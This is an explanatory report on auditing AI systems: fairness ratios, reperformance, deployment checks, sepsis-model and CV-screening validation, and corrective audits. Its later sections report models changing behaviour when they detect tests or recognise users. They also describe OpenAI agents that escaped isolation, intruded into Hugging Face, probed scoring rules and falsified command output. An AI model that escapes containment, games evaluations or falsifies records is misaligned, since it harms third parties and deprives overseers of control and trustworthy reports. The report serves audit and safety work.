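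*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises the mistake of treating the rule as a complete legal test. The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. When a sample is too small to be reliable, agencies can consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. An employer can also justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it predicts job performance, which a validation audit tests.

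The impact ratio can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a system passes 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, yet the second group's rejection rate is four times as high. Rates of 4% and 3% fail the four-fifths rule even though they differ by only one percentage point. Readers are more likely to notice such cases if the auditor reports both rates, the ratio and the gap.

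Small tests produce ratios below 0.80 quite easily. *AgentFairBench* (2026) presented AI agents with 24 invented profiles under different names. In one hiring test, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50.0% of candidates with names coded as white and male and 64.6% of those with names coded as black and female, an impact ratio of 0.774. This was the only ratio below 0.80 in 34 comparisons. Scores in that comparison also favored the candidates with names coded as black and female, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper still treats the ratio as a screening result, because 24 chosen profiles don't represent a population of applicants.

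*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) accounts for sampling error by counting adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.80 and the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. The CV system's result meets both conditions with 1,000 applicants per group, but only the first with 50. The paper also analyses each position separately when one vendor's algorithm serves many hiring processes.

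Pooling jobs can create a difference between groups that exists in none of the jobs. Suppose the hospital selects 50% of applicants for nursing posts and 25% for portering posts, whichever group they belong to. If 600 people in group A and 200 in group B apply for nursing, and the other 400 and 800 apply for portering, the hospital again selects 400 people from group A and 300 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75 overall but 1.0 for each job. Pooling can also hide a difference, when group A has the higher selection rate for one job and group B has it for another.

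The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to an employer's likely intent. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion doesn't end private and state-law claims or amend Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The EEOC then submitted a proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but none appears to have come out by early December. An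 auditor can still calculate the ratio, but should explain why 0.80 is the threshold and not assume that federal agencies will continue to use it.

### Re-running the developer's tests

A developer may have thousands of test results. Repeating every test would be expensive, so the auditor can re-run a random sample, a technique that accountants call reperformance. The developer hands over the full list of tests before the auditor chooses which ones to repeat. If the developer had misreported 2% of its results, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one misreported result. If it had misreported 0.5%, the chance would be about 63%.

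The CV system should give the same CV the same score each time, so the auditor can look for exact matches. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on each run, so the auditor compares pass rates instead. If the developer reported a 95% pass rate, the auditor would expect about 190 passes in 200 re-runs. A result of 187 could easily be chance, but 178 would need an explanation.

Matching results show that the developer reported its tests accurately, but the tests may still be poor. Suppose the developer tested the system on extracting qualifications from 950 English CVs and 50 French ones, and reported 97% accuracy. The system could have handled every English CV correctly and failed on 30 of the 50 French ones. The auditor therefore breaks down the results, checks how the developer marked the system's answers, and looks in the logs for tests that the developer ran but didn't report.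 Then the auditor adds cases of the kinds that the developer tested too little.

### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

The audit's findings may not apply to the system customers use if it differs from the one tested. If the auditor can inspect the model's files, the simplest check is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. The auditor computes the hash of the tested copy and compares it with the hash of the copy that serves customers. Changing even one number in the model would almost certainly change the hash.

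Identical model files can still behave differently if the deployed product has different instructions, filters or numerical precision, or if the hospital has changed its cut-off. When Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues compared 24 models for the Transluce study described below, they sent all their requests for two families of models to a single hosting company to keep each model's precision constant. An auditor should record these settings as well as the model's name.

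If the auditor can't inspect the files, they can send the same inputs to the test copy and, through an ordinary customer account, to the live service. For the CV system, each of 200 CVs should get the same score from both. For a chatbot, the auditor compares the distribution of answers over many runs. Matching results make it less likely that the test copy is a different system from the live one, but the two could still differ on inputs that nobody tried.

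The developer could also change the live service a day later. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of how a service behaves and whether its configuration has drifted. The auditor could, for example, resubmit a small set of CVs every night and investigate any change in the scores.

### Leaked tests and selected evidence

If a benchmark's questions and answers enter a model's training data, the model may score well by reproducing the answers, without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. An auditor can check for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the scores. A much lower score on the new questions suggests that the published result depended on exposure to the old ones. The new questions also lose value with use, because a developer that hosts the model can read whatever the auditor sends to it and could train on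 it.

Companies in other industries have built products that detect when they are being tested, and Vadlamani and colleagues cite two cases. In the 1990s the software company Pendragon accused Sun Microsystems of tailoring its Java software to Pendragon's speed benchmark. Volkswagen later programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Repeating the official test would have produced the same low readings each time. Measurements on the road exposed the higher emissions because the software did not detect a test there.

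An auditee can also mislead an auditor with genuine records by choosing which ones to hand over. In the CV example, removing 100 rejected applicants from group B leaves 300 selected out of 900. Group B's selection rate rises to 33%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths rule. Every remaining record is authentic, so checking them one by one would not reveal the omission. The auditor could catch it by comparing the number of records with the hospital's own count of applications, or by drawing the sample directly from the hospital's database.

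*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) found that the 35 audit practitioners interviewed struggled to obtain high-quality, uncompromised data and to protect the integrity of their audits.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model can also respond to signs of a test even if no one programmed it to cheat. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study that used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Leading models of the time distinguished tests from real use almost as well as people did, although they tended to overestimate the likelihood of a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested during what its evaluators called a "somewhat clumsy" check for political flattery.

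Some tests insert text into the model's side of the conversation to see how it continues. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected 9–35% of insertions that conflicted with its preferences, with no false alarms. Models often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning the insertion, so an auditor could mistake a reaction to the test for ordinary good conduct.

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published a study of whether models also respond to who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the same tasks while changing the apparent user. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

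- prominent people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the prominent group
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general US population, who served as the baseline

The model could see the user's email address and a short note about their name and work. Each identity received the same set of about 100 items per task, so differences in the questions could not explain the results. Comparing the prominent group with their invented colleagues separated the effect of a famous name from that of an employer.

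| Task | Average change for prominent AI figures, compared with the general population |
|---|---|
| Predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas | Confidence 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimate its chance of solving hard exam questions | Estimate 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade an AI's answer from 1 to 10 | Grade 0.11 points lower |
| Respond to borderline harmful requests | Similar refusal rate, but reasoning in 10 percentage points more trials |

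The invented colleagues produced smaller changes in the same direction on confidence and grading. Some individuals produced much larger changes. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 percentage points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests with suspicion. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, the model was 14 points more likely to treat them with suspicion. The study found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

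The team then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 models, and the fall was statistically significant in 16 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Reading the newest models' reasoning would have revealed little. In this comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

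These results are good evidence that the effect exists, but they don't show how often it would change an audit's verdict. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped others that had not, including one in which the model judged from transcripts whether another model had gamed its task. They also mostly measured stated confidence, grades and responses to fixed prompts, rather than performance on long tasks.

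A change of 1.4 points is smaller than the sampling error in many audits, but a larger sample won't remove the change if every test comes from the same recognisable auditor. A seven-point change in suspicion could also matter when the auditor is testing safeguards. As a precaution, auditors can run the same tests under several ordinary identities as well as their own and compare the results.

### Would sampling real use solve the problem?

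Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks test environments are not enough. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, is not convinced by having people evaluate a random sample of real interactions, which he told Krywko "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

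Chiodo's approach is better for estimating how a released system usually behaves, because real users supply names, wording and purposes that the auditor would otherwise have to imitate convincingly. Steinhardt's objection matters most for rare or new failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including it. Before release, there may be no real conversations to sample.

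An auditor can combine the two by replaying real requests, with users' permission and private details removed, on a new version before its release. This makes the wording more realistic, but removing the details also removes some clues the model may respond to. The auditor still has to write tests for dangerous requests that few users have made so far.

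## How does a validation audit decide whether a system is fit for its use?

A system can pass every functional test and still be unfit for a particular use. The tests may measure the wrong thing or cover the wrong people. For example, the developer may have tested the CV-screening system on accountants' CVs, which look very different from porters' CVs. Recruiters may also act on the scores in ways that nobody tested.

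The auditor first writes down the intended use, then checks that what the system measures represents what matters for that use. The auditor also tests the system on local data and observes the people who work with it. The audit's conclusion sets limits on the use and lists the changes that would make the conclusion invalid. Medicine and banking both have established methods for parts of this work.

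### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

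In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the organisations that supplied the model's training data. They used records of 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. The table counts the stays in which the score reached 6, the level at which the hospitals' software alerted staff.

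| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. About 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model correctly flagged 843 cases, but that count overstates its benefit because clinicians gave timely antibiotics in all but 183 of them.

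In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained the gap between the two sets of results. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh thought this definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to patients or hospitals, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

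### Does the measure stand for what matters?

Researchers call this question construct validity. A sepsis model is useful if it warns clinicians about patients they have not yet recognised as ill, so the timing of the warning matters as much as its accuracy. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this on 77,582 stays at the same university's hospitals. They calculated the Epic model's performance three times, changing only which scores they counted.

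| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did slightly worse than guessing when it had to predict sepsis ahead of the clinicians. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient formally met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy probably reflected doctors' existing suspicions of infection. Early scores also draw on less data, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but that explanation would not help a hospital that needs early warnings.

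A functional auditor could have recalculated the 0.87 figure and confirmed it. The error is treating it as evidence that the model gives useful warnings.

The CV system has a similar problem, because it uses past hiring decisions as a stand-in for job performance. An auditor can check this by scoring the old CVs of nurses and porters whom the hospital hired before it had the system, then comparing the scores with their supervisors' later ratings. If nurses with high scores were rated no better than those with low scores, the system may be predicting something other than good nursing. The comparison is limited because supervisors can be biased and nobody has ratings for the applicants whom the hospital turned down.

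### Do the results hold locally?

External validity is the extent to which a result carries over to other people, places and times. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of Epic's first model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means almost all the variation between results came from real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't assume its own result would be close to the average.

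Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each customer can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems after they had switched to the new version. It did better than the old one at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. It did worst at the two sites that were each a single large specialist centre, where patients tended to develop sepsis later in their stay.

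The four sites also needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to alert staff at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could have waited until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

The auditor must also choose a unit of measurement that matches the use. At Michigan, 13% of the patients whose score crossed the threshold developed sepsis during their stay. When each score above the threshold is counted separately, about 2% were followed by sepsis within four hours. The 13% figure suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, and the 2% figure suits one that plans to send a nurse to the bedside at every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*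 criticises most studies of such models for lacking a comprehensive approach to validation.

The 2026 results are much stronger evidence for the new version than Epic's own figures, but they have a weakness that is hard to avoid once a system is in use. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert could prompt those orders and then be counted as correct because of them. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the switch. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

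A validation study helps patients only if hospitals act on it. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

### How do people act on the output?

At the four health systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. A nurse who has answered 20 false alarms may be slow to answer the next one, and the auditor therefore needs to see what staff do when an alert arrives.

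There is no standard way to audit how people and AI work together. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that such audits lack good benchmarks and that it is unclear where an evaluator should begin. Some researchers have compared people's decisions with the system's output. For example, one study of a child protection tool examined whether and how social workers changed their own risk scores after seeing the algorithm's.

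For the CV system, the auditor could run an experiment on old applications. All the recruiters judge the same CVs, but half the recruiters see the true scores and half see scores the auditor has raised by 20 points. If recruiters shortlist more people when the scores are higher, they are relying on the scores instead of their own reading. The hospital could then hide the scores from them.

Hiding the scores would not help applicants below the cut-off, because recruiters never read their CVs. Recruiters can correct the system when it passes an unsuitable applicant but not when it rejects a suitable one, so calling this "human review" would be misleading.

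The auditor also can't rely on recruiters to report problems. The US bank regulators' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011) notes that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them. Recruiters who now have less than half as much to read may feel that the system works very well.

### Model validation in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to detect fraud and to estimate losses. For 15 years, their regulators' 2011 guidance, often called SR 11-7, shaped how American banks checked these models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several related documents that the agencies withdrew at the same time, including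 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes three parts of validation:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and the tests its developers ran.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's output with what happened, such as predicted and actual loan defaults.
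- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Validation normally takes place before a bank first uses a model. In urgent cases, the bank can use the model before validating it, but the agencies then expect the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. A bank that wants to use a model for a new purpose should consider further analysis of that purpose. Both the old and new texts warn that a sound, accurate model can still create high risk if a bank misapplies it.

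The guidance also applies to models a bank buys. A vendor may refuse to share its code or data, but the bank is still expected to understand the model's design and performance, have someone validate it, and monitor its results. The hospital group is in a similar position with its CV system. It can't inspect everything the developer did, but it can check the scores against its own applicants.

Banks usually have their own staff do this work, so its quality depends heavily on whether those staff can speak freely. The agencies call the aim "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who have the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The 2011 text put more weight on separating validators from developers. Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A bank's internal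 auditors generally check that validators follow sound practices, without repeating the validation.

The new guidance is looser in other respects. The old guidance, quoted in ContrarianAI's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12*, called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the timing can now vary with the model and its purpose. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

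It also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for public comment on how banks use such systems. A separate OCC framework (2026) helps bank examiners evaluate what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agentic systems. It covers permitted uses, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. A bank that uses an older kind of model to score loans and a chatbot to talk to borrowers may therefore have to work from two documents.

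### Sound parts and an unsound whole

An auditor can be right about one part of a system or company and wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms it can take when auditors examine the developers of the most capable models.

| Error | A correct finding | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The company's main chatbot has good controls | An internal model has wider permissions and weaker controls |
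| Configuration drift | The product refused dangerous requests during the audit | Engineers have since relaxed a filter or connected a new tool |
| Non-compositional safety and security | The model refuses a harmful request in a single chat | The same model can cause harm when other software links many of its actions together |
| Boundary mismatch in security | The public service has strong protection against intruders | Thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected training system |

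Configuration drift can happen even if the model stays the same, so comparing the tested and deployed model files would not detect most of it. A product's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters, search sources and memory, and on which requests the company sends to which model.

Looking at only one part of a system can also make an auditor too pessimistic. A model that tends to deceive users may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong enough.

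Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge a frontier developer as a whole company. That scope suits an audit of whether the company is managing its risks, but it would be excessive for a hospital that wants to buy one hiring tool. The hospital's auditor should examine the whole hiring process, from the application form to the interview. Suppose many nurses list their qualifications in a table, but the hospital's website drops tables when it converts each CV to plain text. The scoring system would never receive those qualifications. The website and the scoring system might each pass their own tests, and the auditor would find the fault only by sending applications through both.

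Auditors have few tested methods for examining how the parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that did this. Of these, 65.5% only proposed or outlined an approach and did not apply an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Only 10.3% assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, and 6.9% assessed who had the authority to oversee decisions. One audit of AI systems that classify skin cancers reported only measures of the models.

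The review probably misses some recent and commercial practice, because Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases in November 2024 and excluded formal standards. It is still good evidence that published research contains many more plans for such audits than examples of them.

### When does a validation expire?

A system that was fit for its use in January may be unfit by June even if nobody has changed it. Applicants may behave differently, for example by starting to use chatbots to write their CVs. What counts as a good result may also change, for instance if the hospital starts hiring nurses for home visits and needs people who can drive.

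Some of these changes are much easier to see than others. On the day people apply, the hospital can count how many score 60 or more. It may need a year to learn whether the people it hired do the job well, and it may never learn how the people it rejected would have done. A change in the scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the system has got worse.

Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change faster. Monitoring would be automated, each release would be followed by a review, and auditors would examine the company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year. They also propose "live certification" so that outdated findings lapse. If a condition listed on the certificate changes materially, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change.

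Similarly, an aviation company must apply to amend its certificate if changes in its organisation or activities mean it no longer meets the requirements. But AI developers may update their systems far more often than aviation companies reorganise, and there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small update voids a certificate, the developer will spend much of its time waiting for auditors, but if only a new model voids it, the certificate could remain valid while many small changes together make the system unsafe. An auditor can reduce this risk by setting an expiry date as well as listing the changes that void the certificate.

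### The verdict on the CV system

Suppose the auditor takes 500 past applications for clerical jobs and 500 for nursing jobs at the hospital group. Two experienced recruiters read each CV carefully, without seeing the system's score, and agree on who deserved an interview. The auditor compares their judgements with the system's. Before the audit, the hospital group decided that the system must pass at least 85% of suitable applicants, roughly the share its own recruiters pass when reading at their usual speed.

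| | Clerical jobs | Nursing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable applicants | 200 | 250 |
| Suitable applicants who scored 60 or more | 180 (90%) | 150 (60%) |
| All applicants who scored 60 or more | 240 | 200 |

The system meets the target for clerical jobs and cuts the recruiters' reading by about half. For nursing jobs it would reject 100 of the 250 suitable applicants, missing the target by far more than sampling error could explain. The hospital could lower the cut-off for nurses, but if the system had to pass 430 of the 500 applicants to include 225 of the suitable ones, it would save recruiters little reading.

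The auditor could conclude that the system is fit for shortlisting clerical applicants, provided that the hospital keeps its current website and meets the conditions of the preventive auditor's approval. Recruiters would not see the scores, and one of them would still check a sample of low-scoring CVs each month. The conclusion would expire after a year, or sooner if any of these conditions changed.

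The hospital would also track the share of clerical applicants who score 60 or more, which was 48% in the test. With 400 applications a month, random variation would usually leave that share between about 43% and 53%. If the share fell outside this range two months in a row, the auditor would look again.

For nursing jobs, recruiters would go on reading every CV until the developer had a version that could pass the same test.

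## What does a corrective audit do after something goes wrong?

A corrective audit follows an incident, a complaint or a bad result from an earlier audit. The auditor secures the records, reconstructs what happened, and looks for the immediate cause and the conditions that allowed it. The developer or the deploying organisation then fixes the fault, and someone who did not work on the fix tests it. The auditor closes the case once there is evidence that the fix works and that those conditions have changed.

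Suppose the hospital group has used the CV-screening system for clerical jobs since January, under the validation auditor's conditions. In May an applicant for a medical records job complains. She has done the same work at another hospital for nine years, and the system rejected her within a minute.

### From a complaint to its causes

The auditor first asks the hospital and the developer to stop deleting records, because the hospital normally deletes rejected applications after six months and the developer keeps its logs for only 90 days. The auditor needs the applicant's original CV, the text the software extracted from it, her score, and the software version and settings that produced it. The developer also has to keep a copy of the current version, because a hasty repair could destroy the only system that still shows the fault.

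Her CV was in French and scored 41. The developer had updated the software on 2 March. Since then, 100 clerical applicants have sent CVs in French, and only 12 have scored 60 or more. When the auditor runs the same CVs through the old version, 48 reach 60. The auditor then changes the French month names to English and runs the CVs through the new version, and 47 reach 60. The update had stopped the software from recognising months such as "février", so it treated many experienced applicants as having no experience.

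Root-cause analysis looks for what lies behind this immediate cause, often by repeatedly asking why. The developer missed the fault because it tested the update only on English CVs. The hospital did not know about the update and had validated only the earlier version. Its monitoring did not reveal the fault either. Only one CV in ten was in French, so the overall share of applicants scoring 60 or more fell from 48% to about 44%, which was still within the normal range. The recruiter who checked low-scoring CVs each month could not read French and had been swapping the French CVs for English ones.

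A change at any of several points could have exposed the fault sooner, so this failure had no single "root cause". Asking why also has no natural end. An investigator could stop at the recruiter, or go on to ask why a manager gave that job to someone who could not read a tenth of the CVs. A company investigating itself may be tempted to stop before it reaches the manager. The auditor should test each link in the causal chain where possible, as with the month names, and say which links rest on opinion.

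### Why a repair needs its own test

The hospital can limit the harm at once by having recruiters read every French CV, including the 88 that have scored below 60 since March. A week later the developer sends a repair, which translates French CVs into English before scoring them. The complainant's CV now scores 71, and the developer reports that it has fixed the fault.

One CV is weak evidence that the repair works, especially when the developer used that CV to design it. An independent tester therefore tests the system on 200 French CVs from the previous year, which the developer has not seen. Recruiters judge 80 of these applicants suitable. The tester also re-runs 300 English CVs to check whether the repair has broken anything that used to work (regression testing).

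| Test | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|
| The complainant's score | 71 | 73 |
| Suitable applicants with French CVs who scored 60 or more | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| English CVs whose scores changed | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The first repair missed the hospital's target of 85%. The software could now read the dates, but it translated the names of French diplomas into English phrases that the model did not recognise, so the fault now affected qualifications instead of experience. This did not show up in tests on the complainant's own CV because she had an English diploma. The second repair leaves diploma names in French.

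Before closing the case, the auditor wants to see working software, French CVs in the developer's tests, a contract that requires notice of updates, and a few months of checks by a recruiter who reads French. The hospital must also contact the applicants it wrongly rejected. If the software works but other steps remain, the auditor can record the software fault as repaired and keep the rest of the case open.

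### OpenAI's first repair

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI reports that a security tool flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that the models had compromised an internal service. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, rebuilt it and blocked the route they knew about. Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, and tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, the models got back online by a route that the repair had not closed. Someone who re-tested only the old route could have concluded that the repair worked.

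OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains part of what went wrong. In late May, an internal team had seen a model communicating through an unauthorised channel and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. They fixed a security flaw, but the models remained just as inclined to look for another.

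Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July started an investigation, and the next day investigators connected OpenAI's models to the intrusion.

### Three researchers and six days

OpenAI then invited an outside review of how its models had behaved. The reviewers were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

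METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out seven questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on in advance. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although related activity had begun by May and continued until 19 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

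The researchers could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the copies involved. OpenAI had locked it away and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from testing explanations by experiment. For example, they could not give the model tasks it could solve and see whether it still tried to get out.

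OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### What the outside review could verify

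OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one copy of a model, and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI selected all the transcripts. On the second visit, the researchers took a random sample of the messages the copies had sent one another and looked for the senders in the transcripts. They found the senders of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

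OpenAI invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search that the researchers could understand. The fuller set changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit, after the review had been scheduled to end, that some copies had put false output into the records of their own commands. It found false output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

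| Question | What the team did | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the transcripts cover the relevant copies? | Linked 99 of 100 random messages to a copy in the set | Most transcripts lacked a small part of that copy's activity |
| Had OpenAI removed anything from them? | Noticed no sign of redaction | The team relied on OpenAI's word that it had not |
| Had the models falsified them? | Searched every transcript and found small, obvious tests | More skilful falsification would be harder to detect |
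| Did the models try to deceive people? | Searched for examples and found few, mostly weak | The search could have missed rare but serious cases |
| Would OpenAI's remedies work? | Nothing, because the question was out of scope | The whole question |

METR concludes from the first check that the copies in its set produced "well over 95%" of the messages. A true figure of about 95% is still possible with one miss in 100, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim.

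The larger problem was reading the transcripts, of which there were about 1,300, many running to millions of words or word fragments. The researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the incident. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the copy whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The team ran 12 searches across all the transcripts but had no time to read much of the analysis from three of them. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

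### Two reports on the same events

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and METR's was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew on the outside team's work, but the team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

The reports differ about why the models entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. METR found that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and that many already believed their own tasks were impossible. OpenAI's shorter account is closer to METR's. It says many copies carried on after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. The motive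 affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would do little to stop a model that is looking for the scoring rules. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which would have helped readers judge the motive for themselves.

OpenAI and the team also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, yet the team found false output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, or if OpenAI meant changes to existing entries, which the team did not find either. Anyone relying on those logs in a later audit would need to know which explanation is correct.

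Only OpenAI's report deals with how the behaviour arose in training. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. The test made the behaviour worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the copies discussed with one another.

OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation, wider monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training, and clearer responsibility for handling incidents. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This is useful but limited evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to catch. A harder test would use new kinds of misbehaviour, chosen by people who had not built the monitor.

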